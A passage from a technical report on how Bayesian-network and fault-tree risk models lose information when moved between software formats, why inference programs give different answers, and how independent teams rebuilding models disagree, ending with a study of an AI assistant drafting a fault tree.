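3. It applies the formula to each interval. The midpoints are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 days, so the results are 0.06, 0.18, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.54.
4. It writes the intervals as a list of names and the results as a table, and discards the formula.

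The definition of C then looks like this:

```xml
<DEFINITION>
  <FOR>C</FOR>
  <GIVEN>T</GIVEN>
  <TABLE>0.06 0.94  0.18 0.82  0.30 0.70  0.42 0.58  0.54 0.46</TABLE>
</DEFINITION>
```

A recipient who runs the copy gets 0.29, the same as in the original. The results match exactly because the formula is linear and T is uniform. With a nonlinear formula, the answer would usually depend on how the program set the intervals.

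But the recipient can no longer test the assumption behind the result. Suppose an auditor thinks the risk rises by 0.04 a day. In the original, the auditor changes one number, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 0.32. In the copy, the auditor would have to guess the rule from the table and recalculate all ten entries. An auditor who thinks the defenders might take 25 days would also have to add a new interval. The interval names are now just text, so the program doesn't read "8 to 12" as a range of numbers.

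Entering evidence becomes less accurate too. If the defenders are known to take exactly 12 days, the original gives 0.308. The copy gives 0.29 if the analyst selects the interval that ends at 12, or 0.326 if the analyst selects the one that starts there. Arias and colleagues anticipated this problem. ProbModelXML files specify which interval each boundary belongs to, while Netica's format doesn't.

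Something similar happens when a program saves a noisy-OR gate as a table. In the earlier example, with routes that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the table would contain 0.9, 0.8 and 0.98. An auditor who reduces route B's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 also has to change the 0.98 to 0.9. If the auditor forgets, the network no longer follows the noisy-OR rule, and no program will report the error.

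An analyst can save the original formula as a comment in a `PROPERTY` tag. This takes almost no effort and would let a person restore the formula, but another program will treat it as text.

### How a correct table can end up wrong

XMLBIF tables have no row labels, so the meaning of each number depends on its position. A program that assumes a different order can get the wrong model even if it copies every digit correctly.

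Even BIF and XMLBIF use different orders. In XMLBIF the states of the child variable (here "success") change fastest, while in BIF's compact table they change slowest. A program that read the 16 numbers above in BIF's order would calculate a probability of 0.42 for success and 0.70 for failure. A simple check would reveal the error, because these add up to 1.12, but Cozman doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1. If a BIF table is too short, the program is supposed to fill the gaps with zeros, and if it is too long, to discard the excess.

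A mistake in the order of the parents is much harder to detect, because every row still adds up to 1 and the table looks valid. If a program reads the parents of "success" as C, B, A instead of A, B, C, the attacker now needs C plus either A or B. The computed probability of success falls from 0.29 to 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.21.

The order of the states can cause an error that is even harder to notice. Suppose somebody edits the file and lists B's states as "no, yes" instead of "yes, no", without changing any of the numbers. The tables for B and "success" both refer to B's states by position, so the network still gives 0.29 for success, and comparing the headline figures wouldn't reveal the error. But the labels are now reversed, so if the auditor enters "route B is closed", the network returns 0.5 instead of 0.15.

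There is no common convention for the order of a variable's states. Arias and colleagues recommend putting "absent" before "present". Microsoft's XBN example, a medical network, lists "present" first and gives "0.2 0.8" for metastatic cancer. A converter that assumed the recommended order would raise the probability of metastatic cancer from 20% to 80%.

Bugs of this kind occur. A change in aGrUM's *BIFReaderTestSuite.h* (2018) has the description "fix a second bug in BIF reader with proper parents order". In OpenMarkov's *Order of the parents in a table*, a user reported that the program showed parents in reverse after somebody reordered them. The developers of pgmpy fixed a function that had ignored the order of state names when checking whether two tables were equal. An auditor might use such a function to check a copy. According to a comment in aGrUM's current XDSL reader, the program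 goes through the parents in reverse, but the code goes through them forwards. The comment may be out of date, but the reader is worth testing on a network with a known answer before anyone relies on it.

Labels prevent many of these errors. BIF has an alternative layout that names the parents' states in each row, and XBN numbers them. PMML names both the parents' states and the child's state for each probability, so changing the order of the entries has no effect. This makes the files much longer, but preventing errors matters more in an audit.

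BIF's labelled layout can also cause errors, because a file can give a default row for all the combinations that it doesn't list. Cozman gives an example in which two versions of a table for a car's fuel gauge are presented as equivalent but contain different probabilities. In the full version, the first state has probability 0.999 when there is fuel and the battery is strong. The short version omits this row, so the default applies and the probability becomes 0. A programmer who tested a correct BIF reader on the two versions would wrongly conclude that it was broken.

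### Round-trip tests and open libraries

pyAgrum's *Loading and saving graphical models* reports a test in which the program saved two networks in ten formats and loaded them again. One was Asia, a standard teaching example with eight variables. The other had four variables, including an age in whole years and a temperature divided into intervals.

| Format | Asia | Network with mixed variables |
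|---|---|---|
| BIF, Hugin NET, DSL (an older GeNIe format) | names and states kept, variable types lost | failed |
| XDSL | names and states kept, types lost | names and states kept, types lost |
| UAI | names lost | names lost |
| O3PRM | all kept | failed |
| XMLBIF, Python pickle, JGUM, BGUM | all kept | all kept |

The XDSL result is more worrying than the failures because users know when a format fails. The temperature that came back from XDSL looked the same but was no longer a number.

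The test is also weaker than the table suggests, because it compared names, states and types but not probabilities. A scrambled probability table would have passed. The same program also did both the saving and the loading, which was the main weakness of the Brunsbüttel round trip. For Bayesian networks, there seems to be no published counterpart to the Korean team's detailed comparison of SAREX and CAFTA.

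The perfect round-trip score for XMLBIF, which pyAgrum calls BIFXML, shows that pyAgrum can read the files it writes, but not that other programs can. pyAgrum's *Input/Output Formats for Bayesian Networks* recommends the format for exchange with other tools and guarantees that it preserves every feature. But the 1998 format cannot express numerical intervals. In May 2025, aGrUM (2025) announced that its XMLBIF reader and writer now supported "fast syntax", the library's own shorthand for describing variables. If the files rely on this shorthand, another program may reject them or misread the intervals as ordinary names.

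Version 3.0 of pyAgrum introduced JGUM, a text format based on JSON, and BGUM, its binary equivalent. According to pyAgrum's *JGUM / BGUM Format Reference*, both list each variable's parents in order and store noisy-OR gates as rules instead of tables. They also automatically record the software version and the dates the file was created and last changed. This record-keeping is better than Open-PSA's, but for now JGUM and BGUM are two more formats specific to a single program.

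The other two libraries read fewer formats. Jain (2015) listed five for pgmpy: ProbModelXML, XMLBIF, XBN, UAI and PomdpX, a format for decision problems. Tessl's listing for version 1.0.0, released in March 2025, includes XMLBIF, XDSL, NET and UAI. The March 2026 version of bnlearn reads and writes BIF, NET and DSC. However, Scutari warns in *Read and write BIF, NET, DSC and DOT files* that this works on a "best effort" basis, because the code is based on reverse engineering public examples, not on a specification. An unusual but valid file could therefore cause problems.

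Microsoft gave up the DSC format in 1999, but it has stayed in use for a surprisingly long time. According to CausalIQ's *Bayesian Network I/O*, the Python library uses a format called DSC as its own.

An auditor can use these libraries as converters, for example by loading a Hugin NET file in pyAgrum and saving it as XMLBIF for pgmpy. Microsoft's reliance on converters has therefore partly worked, because a network with only discrete tables can be moved to most programs in one or two steps. A sensible check is to compare individual table entries by name in both programs and then enter the same evidence in each. In the example with the reversed labels, closing route B would have revealed the error immediately.

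### Compared with Open-PSA

Open-PSA's format can hold more of the reasoning behind a number. In the patching example, an analyst could define T as a parameter with a uniform distribution from 0 to 20, and the probability of C as 0.03 × T. An auditor could then change the 0.03 in any program that supports these features. XMLBIF leaves out formulas, so it was simpler to implement and more programs can read it.

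A discrete Bayesian network leaves less room for interpretation because it has no event tree instructions or recovery rules. Two programs that load the same tables correctly can differ only in how they calculate.

Companies' own formats remain important in both fields. Ansys medini analyze has an experimental Open-PSA export, but it also exchanges fault trees with Isograph's FaultTree+ through the FaultTree+ XML format. Ansys warns that its exchange functions aren't meant for editing the same tree in two tools. The same caution makes sense for Bayesian networks. An auditor can run a converted copy and report the results, but corrections should go into the original file, which still contains the formulas.

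## Why do Bayesian network programs give different answers to the same network?

Two programs that load the same discrete tables and calculate exactly should return the same probabilities. Agreement is harder with continuous variables, because most programs divide the values into intervals or draw random samples, and both methods cause errors that depend on the settings. Programs also have their own shortcuts for filling in tables, and the same inputs can mean different things in different programs.

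### Discrete tables and exact inference

An engine could calculate any probability in a discrete network by listing every combination of states, but the list soon becomes too long. Salmerón, Rumí and colleagues (2018) note in *A Review of Inference Algorithms for Hybrid Bayesian Networks* that ten variables with three states each have 59,049 combinations, and each additional three-state variable triples the number.

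Variable elimination avoids the full list by removing one variable at a time. For the attack network from the earlier sections, the engine could do the following:

1. It removes C. If the attacker has access and route B works, the attack is certain to succeed. If the attacker has access but B doesn't work, the probability is 0.3, the chance that C works. Without access it is 0.
2. It removes B. With access, the probability is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. Without access it is still 0.
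3. It removes A, which gives 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.29.

Any other order gives the same answer, although in a big network a bad order can create enormous intermediate tables.

Variable elimination has to start again for each new question. Many programs therefore use a junction tree, also called a join tree, which groups the variables into overlapping clusters. The program passes summaries between neighbouring clusters and calculates the probabilities for every variable in the same run. In the attack network, "success" and its three parents must share a cluster, so the tree has only one cluster and saves no work. In larger networks, the size of the biggest cluster largely determines how much computation is needed.

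Both methods rearrange the same sums, so correct programs should differ only by rounding, but faulty inputs can cause bigger differences. Suppose an analyst enters 0.4 and 0.5 as the probabilities that route B works and doesn't work. An engine that uses these numbers unchanged gets a probability of 0.275 for a successful attack, while one that first rescales them to add up to 1 gets 0.306. If the 0.5 was a typing error for 0.6, both results are wrong, so it would be safer for the engine to reject the table.

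Evidence can also be impossible. If an analyst enters both "no access" and "attack succeeded", the engine has to divide zero by zero, which has no correct answer. A good program will report an error, but a worse one could return meaningless numbers or leave the previous results on the screen.

Hugin has a measure for evidence that is possible but suspicious. *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (1990, online copy 2013) defines it as the logarithm of the ratio of the product of the observations' separate probabilities to their joint probability. For "B doesn't work" and "attack succeeded", this is ln(0.6 × 0.29 / 0.09) ≈ 0.66. A positive value may indicate bad data, but this one has an innocent explanation, that the attacker used route C. According to the paper, the meaning of particular positive values needs more study.

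### Dividing continuous variables into intervals

Programs handle continuous variables in different ways. Salmerón and colleagues, one of whom works for Hugin's maker, list AgenaRisk and BayesiaLab as programs that discretise, that is, replace each continuous variable with a finite set of intervals. Analytica uses random sampling. Hugin uses a join tree for conditional Gaussian networks, in which continuous variables have normal distributions and depend on each other linearly.

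In the usual version of those networks, a discrete variable can't depend on a continuous one. The patching example from the previous section breaks this rule, because the chance that route C works depends on the delay T. A Hugin user would therefore have to divide T into intervals too.

To see how large the error can be, suppose an attack requires three independent steps, each with an uncertain probability of success. The analyst describes each probability with a separate Beta(2,18) distribution, which has a mean of 2/(2 + 18) = 0.1 and lies mostly below 0.2. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.1³ = 0.001.

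Now suppose a program divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals and represents each by its midpoint:

| Interval | Midpoint | Probability | Midpoint × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9171 | 0.0917 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0820 | 0.0246 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| above 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.9 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |

The mean rises from 0.1 to about 0.117, an error of about 17%. Multiplying three such factors gives 0.00159, which is about 59% too high. The main cause is the first interval, where the values average about 0.087 but the program uses 0.1.

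With more intervals, the error shrinks quickly:

| Equal intervals | Mean of one factor | Product of three | Error in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1167 | 0.00159 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1014 | 0.00104 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.1001 | 0.00100 | 0.3% |

A program that represented each interval by its average value would get exactly 0.001, even with five intervals. Two programs can therefore use identical intervals and still give different answers. An auditor can test for this error by doubling the number of intervals and checking whether the answer changes.

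Using more intervals takes much more computation when variables are closely connected. *Inference in hybrid Bayesian networks* (Langseth, Nielsen and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a system whose three components share an environment. With 30 intervals per variable, the engine has to add up about 800,000 numbers. With ten components, it would have to add up about 2 × 10¹⁶.

AgenaRisk's developers tried to solve this problem by letting the program choose the intervals. In *Modelling Dependable Systems using Hybrid Bayesian Networks*, Neil, Tailor and colleagues contrast their method with the 2005 versions of Hugin and Netica, in which users had to define the intervals in advance. Those intervals stayed fixed even if new evidence showed that the true value was probably in a range where they were much too wide.

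AgenaRisk's method, dynamic discretisation, works as follows:

1. The program chooses a few initial intervals for each continuous variable.
2. It calculates the probabilities of the intervals, taking account of any evidence.
3. It estimates how poorly a flat line represents the distribution within each interval, and splits the worst intervals.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the result is accurate enough.

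For a Beta(2,18) variable, the program should produce many narrow intervals below 0.2 and a few wide ones above it. This approach builds on *Nonuniform Dynamic Discretization in Hybrid Networks* (Kozlov and Koller, 1997). In that paper's test, uneven intervals were about four times as precise as the same number of equal ones.

Neil and colleagues tested AgenaRisk by estimating a system's failure rate after five failures in 2,000 hours. After 50 rounds of splitting, the program gave 0.00249 failures per hour, close to the exact answer of 0.0025. However, the program's own developers ran the test, and it covers a simple model with one main unknown.

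In the same example, Neil and colleagues also report a 0.244 probability of "surviving 600 hours". This figure matches the probability that the *average* time between failures is more than 600 hours. The probability that the system runs for 600 hours without failing is about (2,000/2,600)⁵ = 0.27. An outsider who relied on the wording to recompute the example would get 0.27 and might wrongly blame the software for the difference.

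Dynamic discretisation also has its own settings. Neil and colleagues used 50 rounds for the failure rate but 25 for a second example about a faulty sensor. To match an AgenaRisk result closely, an auditor needs the model and either the number of rounds or the stopping rule.

### Random sampling

A sampling engine doesn't need intervals, but its answer changes from run to run. The error can be large when a few extreme outcomes dominate the average, as they often do for financial losses.

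Suppose the loss from an attack is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of σ = 2. The average loss is then about 7.4 times the median, and the worst 2.3% of attacks account for half of it. The relative standard error of the estimated average from n samples is

√(exp(σ²) − 1) / √n ≈ 7.3 / √n.

With σ = 2, 10,000 samples give a standard error of about 7%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 540,000 samples. With σ = 1, about 17,000 samples are enough to reach 1%.

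If two correct programs each use 10,000 samples of the σ = 2 loss, the typical gap between their averages is about 10%, so an auditor who sees such a gap has no reason to suspect a mistake. Medians are easier to compare, because their standard error is only about 2.5%. A program may also understate its error, because it usually estimates the standard error from the spread of the samples, which will look too small if the run missed the most extreme losses.

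Evidence makes sampling harder. The simplest method draws values for all the variables and discards the cases that contradict the evidence. If the evidence is very rare, few or no samples remain. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which the relevant cases are more common, and then weights each sample to correct for this. Salmerón and colleagues explain that its accuracy depends on how well that distribution is chosen, so two programs can use the same number of samples and have very different errors.

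Another common method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), generates each sample from the previous one, so the samples are not independent. 1,000 of them may contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. Analysts usually discard the early samples, which still depend on the starting point, and have to judge when the rest are good enough.

*Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) states that sampling methods for networks with both discrete and continuous variables are hard to automate, because they generally either are inefficient or converge at unknown rates. It proposes first removing the continuous variables with techniques from structural engineering. The remaining network is discrete, so any program with exact inference can compute it. This is useful for an audit, although the auditor would also have to check how the continuous variables were removed.

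Programs can also differ in how they add up losses. *Performing Bayesian Risk Aggregation using Discrete Approximation Algorithms with Graph Factorization* (Lin, 2014) explains that an organisation's total loss is the sum of an uncertain number of separate losses. If there are exactly 100 attacks a year, each with the lognormal loss above, drawing 100 separate losses and adding them gives a total with a standard deviation of 73% of its mean. Drawing one loss and multiplying it by 100 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 732% of it. If one analyst multiplied by mistake, the averages would still match, but the estimated chance of a disastrous year would be very different.

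### Seeds and random number generators

These programs get their "random" numbers from a generator, a fixed rule that produces a sequence from a starting number called the seed. Running the same program with the same seed and settings should normally give exactly the same result, apart from rounding differences that parallel processing can cause.

A seed is much less useful in another program, which may have a different generator or use the same generator's numbers in a different order. Suppose the first three numbers are 0.45, 0.6 and 0.2, and an event happens if its number is below its probability. If a program assigns the numbers to A, B and C in that order, the attacker gains access and route C works, so the attack succeeds. If it assigns them to C, B and A, neither route works and the attack fails. Adding an irrelevant variable to the model can also change which number each event gets.

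A fixed seed can also create false confidence. If a run happens to overestimate the average loss by 10%, every rerun with that seed will repeat the error. It's better to report the seed and run the model with several other seeds, because the spread of the results shows how much of a disagreement could be due to chance.

### Features that mean different things

Some differences arise because programs interpret the same input numbers differently. In Neil and colleagues' reliability example, the failure rate starts with a gamma distribution whose parameters are 0.001 and 1,000. The second parameter is a scale, but some programs treat it as a rate, which is 1 divided by the scale. Entering 1,000 as a rate would reduce the final estimate from 0.0025 to about 0.0017.

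**Noisy-OR gates.** In the previous section's noisy-OR gates, the effect never happens without one of the listed causes. *Canonical Models*, a set of teaching slides, calls this assumption unrealistic and describes the usual remedy, a leak, which represents all the causes the model leaves out. Users can enter each cause's probability either excluding the leak, which is Díez's definition, or including it, which is Henrion's.

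Suppose an account has a leak probability of 0.2, and the analyst enters 0.4 for a phishing email and 0.3 for a stolen password. If both causes are present, the chance that the account is compromised depends on the definition:

| Interpretation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.58 |
| Díez: inputs exclude the leak | 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.664 |
| Henrion: inputs include the leak | 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.475 |

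The two definitions are mathematically equivalent if the analyst converts the inputs, but the expert must be asked a different question for each. Henrion's version needs an estimate of how often accounts are compromised when phishing is the only listed cause present. For Díez's version, the expert has to imagine that the unlisted causes are absent too, a situation that is harder to observe. Henrion's generalisations of the gate date from *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 1987, online copy 2013), which illustrated them with a network of about 30 variables.

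In *Netview file format*, Pradhan (1995) describes a format that repeats the leak in every parent's table, and admits that this is redundant and unclear. A program that treated each repeat as a separate cause would count the leak more than once. With two parents and a leak of 0.2, it would calculate the chance of the effect when both parents are absent as 0.36 instead of 0.2.

**Ranked nodes.** AgenaRisk has ranked nodes for scales such as "very low" to "very high". On a five-state scale, each state covers a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. The program can fill in a node's probability table from a normal distribution, cut off at 0 and 1, whose mean is a weighted average of the parents. With three five-state parents, the analyst enters a few weights and a measure of spread instead of 125 rows of probabilities.

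An auditor who wants to rebuild such a table elsewhere has to know how the program turns a parent's state into a number. Suppose a variable has one parent, which is in the middle state, and the standard deviation is 0.1. If the calculation uses the midpoint of the parent's interval, the variable is also in the middle state with probability 0.68. If it averages over the whole interval, the probability is 0.61. Exporting the finished table avoids this problem but loses the weights.

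**Soft evidence** is an uncertain observation, such as a scan that suggests with "80% confidence" that route B works. This could mean that the probability that B works should now be 0.8, which makes the chance of a successful attack 0.43. It could also mean that the scan's result is four times as likely if B works as if it doesn't, which raises the probability that B works from 0.4 to 0.73 and makes the chance of a successful attack about 0.40. Both calculations are legitimate, so a report should state which one the analyst intended.

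**Default priors.** Many programs can learn probability tables from data. *A Guide to Bayesian Networks Software Packages for Structure and Parameter Learning* (2025) lists several methods for GeNIe, including maximum likelihood, which uses the observed frequencies, and maximum a posteriori, which combines them with a prior.

Suppose route C worked in none of ten tests. Maximum likelihood gives it a probability of 0. A prior equivalent to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives 1/12, or 0.083, and a prior equivalent to five of each gives 0.25. The chance of a successful attack is 0.20, 0.225 or 0.275, respectively. If a user accepts the program's default prior, it may not appear in the report. Once the program has saved the finished table, the network can be transferred without the prior, but anyone who repeats the learning step needs it.

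### What published comparisons have tested

Langseth and colleagues applied several methods to one small model of human reliability to calculate how likely a person is to perform all four tasks correctly. Two continuous variables affect whether the person performs each task correctly.

| Method | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate numerical value | 0.173865 | – |
| Five intervals per variable | 0.176999 | +1.8% |
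| Truncated exponentials | 0.176819 | +1.7% |
| Variational approximation | 0.140329 | −19.3% |
| Sampling, 1,000 draws | 0.17466 | +0.5% |

Truncated exponentials replace the flat line in each interval with a combination of exponential curves. The variational method replaces a difficult function with a simpler one that never exceeds it, so its answer here is a lower bound. Sampling came closest, partly by luck, because the standard error with 1,000 draws is about 4%.

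Five intervals worked much better here than in the Beta(2,18) example because both variables have symmetrical distributions, which the intervals cover evenly. However, discretisation approximated the two variables' joint distribution poorly once the person had got all four tasks right, especially at extreme values. The variational method approximated it well, although its main result was poor.

This comparison covered methods, not commercial programs. A more recent paper, *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), includes several open Python libraries in its test and reports the following average errors for discrete networks, where 0 is perfect. For a yes-or-no variable, the error is the difference between the calculated probability and the true one.

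| Program and method | 10 variables | 100 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| pgmpy, maximum likelihood tables | 0.061 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| pgmpy, tables learned with a prior | 0.061 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| pomegranate | 0.068 | no result | timed out |
| Pyro, importance sampling | 0.151 | 0.215 | timed out |
| The paper's own method | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.085 |

Most of pgmpy's error of six percentage points probably comes from the learned tables rather than from its exact inference, because the programs first had to learn the networks from data. The choice of prior made almost no difference, presumably because there was plenty of data. Some entries seem to cover only some of the five runs: two for pomegranate with 10 variables, and one for pgmpy with a prior and 1,000 variables.

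The pomegranate result is also hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the program's inference was exact. The benchmark's label for it ends in "ve", the usual abbreviation for variable elimination, which is an exact method. But *pgmpy* (2023), a paper about the pgmpy library, describes pomegranate as supporting only approximate inference. The two papers may have used different versions, or the label may be wrong. An auditor should check which method a program uses before treating its answer as exact.

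Other comparisons mostly cover speed or features. *Fast Parallel Exact Inference on Bayesian Networks* (2022) timed several exact engines on 2,000 test cases per network. On the largest task, the open-source program UnBBayes took almost three days, while the paper's new engine took less than one hour. In *Application possibilities of LBN for civil engineering issues*, Siemaszko and Apollo assessed how useful OpenMarkov, Hugin and AgenaRisk were for a real engineering example.

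Controlled comparisons of the programs' answers seem to be rare, and no published test appears to run the same set of networks through Hugin, Netica, GeNIe and AgenaRisk and report the differences in probability. This gap is minor for discrete networks, because an auditor can compare two exact engines in a few minutes. It matters more for networks with continuous variables, because the evidence for AgenaRisk's accuracy comes largely from people connected with the program. For instance, Lin's tests of related algorithms were part of a thesis supervised by two of AgenaRisk's developers, Martin Neil and Norman Fenton.

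## How closely do independent teams agree when they rebuild a model?

A team that rebuilds a model has to choose again which failures to include, how they combine and often which data to use, whereas a transfer keeps all of the original analysts' choices. Figures from separately built models of very similar plants have differed by a factor of ten or more, while most of the differences between programs described so far were below a factor of two.

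### The Ispra exercises

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, began giving teams of analysts the same problem and comparing their answers. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four of these exercises, which covered the reliability of a single system, common cause failures, human reliability and the modelling of event sequences.

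The most useful finding for an auditor, from work on system reliability, is that each team's own error range was significantly narrower than the spread of values across the teams. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports this, citing a 1986 paper by Aniello Amendola, who also co-wrote the 2002 report. For example, one team might give a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, with a range from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and another might give 10⁻³, with a range from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³. These ranges don't overlap. Each team has allowed for uncertainty in its inputs, but not for the chance that another team would have drawn a different fault tree.

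Organisers can find out where such a gap comes from by making the teams share a fault tree while they keep their own data. Sharing a tree can also widen the gap. Suppose two teams model the attack example. The first gets the usual 0.29. The second thinks that route C works only when route B does, and puts the chance of access at 0.8 instead of 0.5, so it gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the second team adopts the first team's tree but keeps its own data, its answer rises to 0.464. The gap grows from 0.03 to 0.174, about six times wider, because the second team's original tree had offset most of the effect of its higher chance of access.

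The second Ispra exercise dealt with common cause failures. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams analysed the West German Grohnde reactor's auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when the normal supply fails. The teams had to identify the dependent failures as well as model and quantify them, so their analyses could differ before they quantified anything.

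Data on common cause failures are also easy to misuse. One participant's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warns of two types of error that give extremely pessimistic results when analysts apply data to a system with a different degree of redundancy. Suppose the data come from plants with two pumps, where a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause that disables both. An analyst who applies the same fraction to a plant with four pumps, each of which fails with probability 0.01, gets a probability of about 0.001 for losing all four. If only a quarter of the shared causes that disable two pumps would disable four, the probability is about 0.00025, so two teams with the same data could differ by a factor of four.

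The Joint Research Centre recruited fifteen teams from eleven countries for the exercise on human reliability, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988). Analysts have especially wide room to disagree about operator errors, because there is rarely a failure record for the exact situation in the model.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The project that Lauridsen and colleagues describe ran from 1998 to 2001 and applied the same approach to a chemical plant. Seven teams analysed an ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a truck station. The teams included the UK's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of Bologna.

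The teams differed widely in how often they expected the same accidents to happen and how bad they expected the consequences to be, even though the organisers had given them a lot of help. All the teams could visit the site, each received the answers to every team's questions, and the consortium agreed on common assumptions. The organisers also left detailed analysis of human and managerial factors out of the project. Teams working only from a written report, with no chance to ask questions, would probably have differed more.

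*EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* sorts the causes of the differences in frequency into three groups. Teams used different kinds of model, including fault trees, event trees and simpler models built on generic data. They also included different events and used different numbers for the same events.

These causes overlap in practice. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that two ways of dividing a system should in theory give similar frequencies if the analysts adapt the data consistently. The plant has 1,500 metres of pipe between the refrigerated tank and the pressurised ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that one team multiplies this length by 10⁻⁷ ruptures per metre per year and gets 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ ruptures per year. Another team treats the pipe as three sections, takes a rate of 10⁻⁵ per section per year from a database of much shorter sections, and gets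 3 × 10⁻⁵. The fivefold difference comes from how the second team divided the pipe, although it looks like a disagreement about data.

Shared software wouldn't have solved the problem either. Lauridsen and colleagues say that different analysts have often got significantly different results from the same computer code for physical effects.

The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most. This is encouraging for a company deciding what to fix first, but less so for one that has promised to stay below a fixed level of risk. Some teams used a deterministic approach, which doesn't weigh accidents by probability, and their rankings could be completely different.

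### Models of plants that should look alike

Some nuclear plants are nearly identical but have separate risk models, so their results can also be compared. The Union of Concerned Scientists (online copy 2019) collected several examples. Some events at the Callaway plant were supposedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core than the same events at its sister plant, Wolf Creek. Watts Bar and Sequoyah, in Tennessee, have the same design and owner, but the first estimate of accident likelihood was about 13 times higher for Watts Bar. After some recalculations, the gap fell to a factor of two. The results for Indian Point's units 2 and 3 differed less, by a little over 25%.

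The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns on nuclear safety, so it had a reason to choose striking cases. Some of the gaps may also reflect real differences between the plants. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's (2017) comparison of risk assessments for the EPR, a reactor built in several countries, has a whole chapter on how the designs differ. Still, recalculation removed most of the gap between Watts Bar and Sequoyah. This is only partly reassuring, because analysts are more likely to look for mistakes in a figure that seems too high than in one that seems about right, so errors that make a figure too low may survive.

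Here are those gaps next to some of the software differences from earlier sections:

| What differed | Difference in the result |
|---|---|
| Version and build of the engine, one US plant model | none |
| Program, the APR1400 model moved from SAREX to CAFTA | about 0.5% |
| Calculation method, the Leibstadt model in RiskSpectrum | a third |
| Translation that lost the order of failures, emergency power model | factor of 8 |
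| Separate models of sister plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah | factor of 13, later 2 |

Differences in software can cause as much disagreement as differences between teams, as they did with the emergency power model, but in that case the translation had changed what the model represented. When two programs compute the same logic and the events are rare, differences between teams usually cause more disagreement.

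The NRC's SPAR models come closest to a permanent programme of rebuilding. The agency's inspector general found that most of the disagreement between them and the operators' models comes from input assumptions and starting conditions. An analyst can test for this by putting one side's inputs into the other side's model. Suppose a regulator's version of the attack model uses 0.8 for the chance of access and gives 0.464, while the company's uses 0.5 and gives 0.29. If the regulator enters 0.5 and also gets 0.29, the logic isn't in dispute, and the two sides can concentrate on the evidence for each input. If a gap remains, they can compare cut sets.

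Each time the regulator accepts the company's explanation and changes its own model, the two results get closer, but the regulator's model becomes less independent. A regulator that kept its result from before any discussion would have a better measure of how far two competent teams can differ.

Spain's nuclear regulator is also building standardised models of the country's plants, so that its view of the risk doesn't depend on the operators. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021) mention this effort in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* and describe their own generic models for the two main types of reactor. Their model for pressurised water reactors has only 249 basic events, compared with 14,343 in the industry model that Vedros and colleagues ran. Even so, Ayoub and colleagues report good agreement with detailed assessments in the literature.

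That suggests a rebuild doesn't always need the original's level of detail. But the models are meant for order-of-magnitude estimates, so "good agreement" is a much looser standard here than in a transfer. They cover only accidents that start inside the plant while it is running, and they make some deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that staff can't recover most failed safety systems. A match with a detailed model could partly result from simplifications whose errors cancel out.

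### What happened in a field with an exchange standard

Biologists who model processes inside cells have an established exchange format, SBML. Their models are usually sets of equations with fixed inputs, so in principle they should be easier to rebuild than a model of a nuclear plant. Tiwari and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, tried to reproduce 455 published models from 152 journals. They couldn't reproduce 49% of the models from the information in the papers. They reproduced another 12% of the total through trial-and-error corrections or with help from the original authors, but couldn't reproduce the remaining 37%.

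Models couldn't be reproduced mainly because parameter values or starting concentrations were missing, or because the published equations had structural errors. When Tiwari and colleagues contacted the researchers whose models they couldn't reproduce, fewer than 30% replied.

When a team fails to rebuild a model, the original result may still be correct, because a scientist may have left just one number out of the paper. But these failures show that an exchange format is little help unless people share the file, and that waiting to ask for missing details is risky.

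Even careful documentation can contain mistakes that a reader could resolve with the model file. In Ayoub and colleagues' table of how often accidents start, "General Transient (PWR)" appears twice, with averages of about 0.68 and 0.74 per year. The second entry is presumably for boiling water reactors. Someone who used the wrong row would be off by 8% for that event. Ayoub and colleagues have put the model online, so readers can check.

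### Can AI agents do the rebuilding?

Rebuilding a large model by hand can take months, so few people do it. AI agents could make it much faster. There is little evidence from risk models, and it is old, but it shows which mistakes to look for.

In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024) asked Microsoft's Copilot to write an Open-PSA fault tree for a three-component system that needs two working components. The system fails if A and B, A and C, or B and C fail, but Copilot left out the last pair. If each component fails with probability 0.1, the correct system failure probability is 0.028, and Copilot's tree gives 0.019. In another attempt, Copilot wrote a tree for a system that needs only one working component, which would give 0.001.

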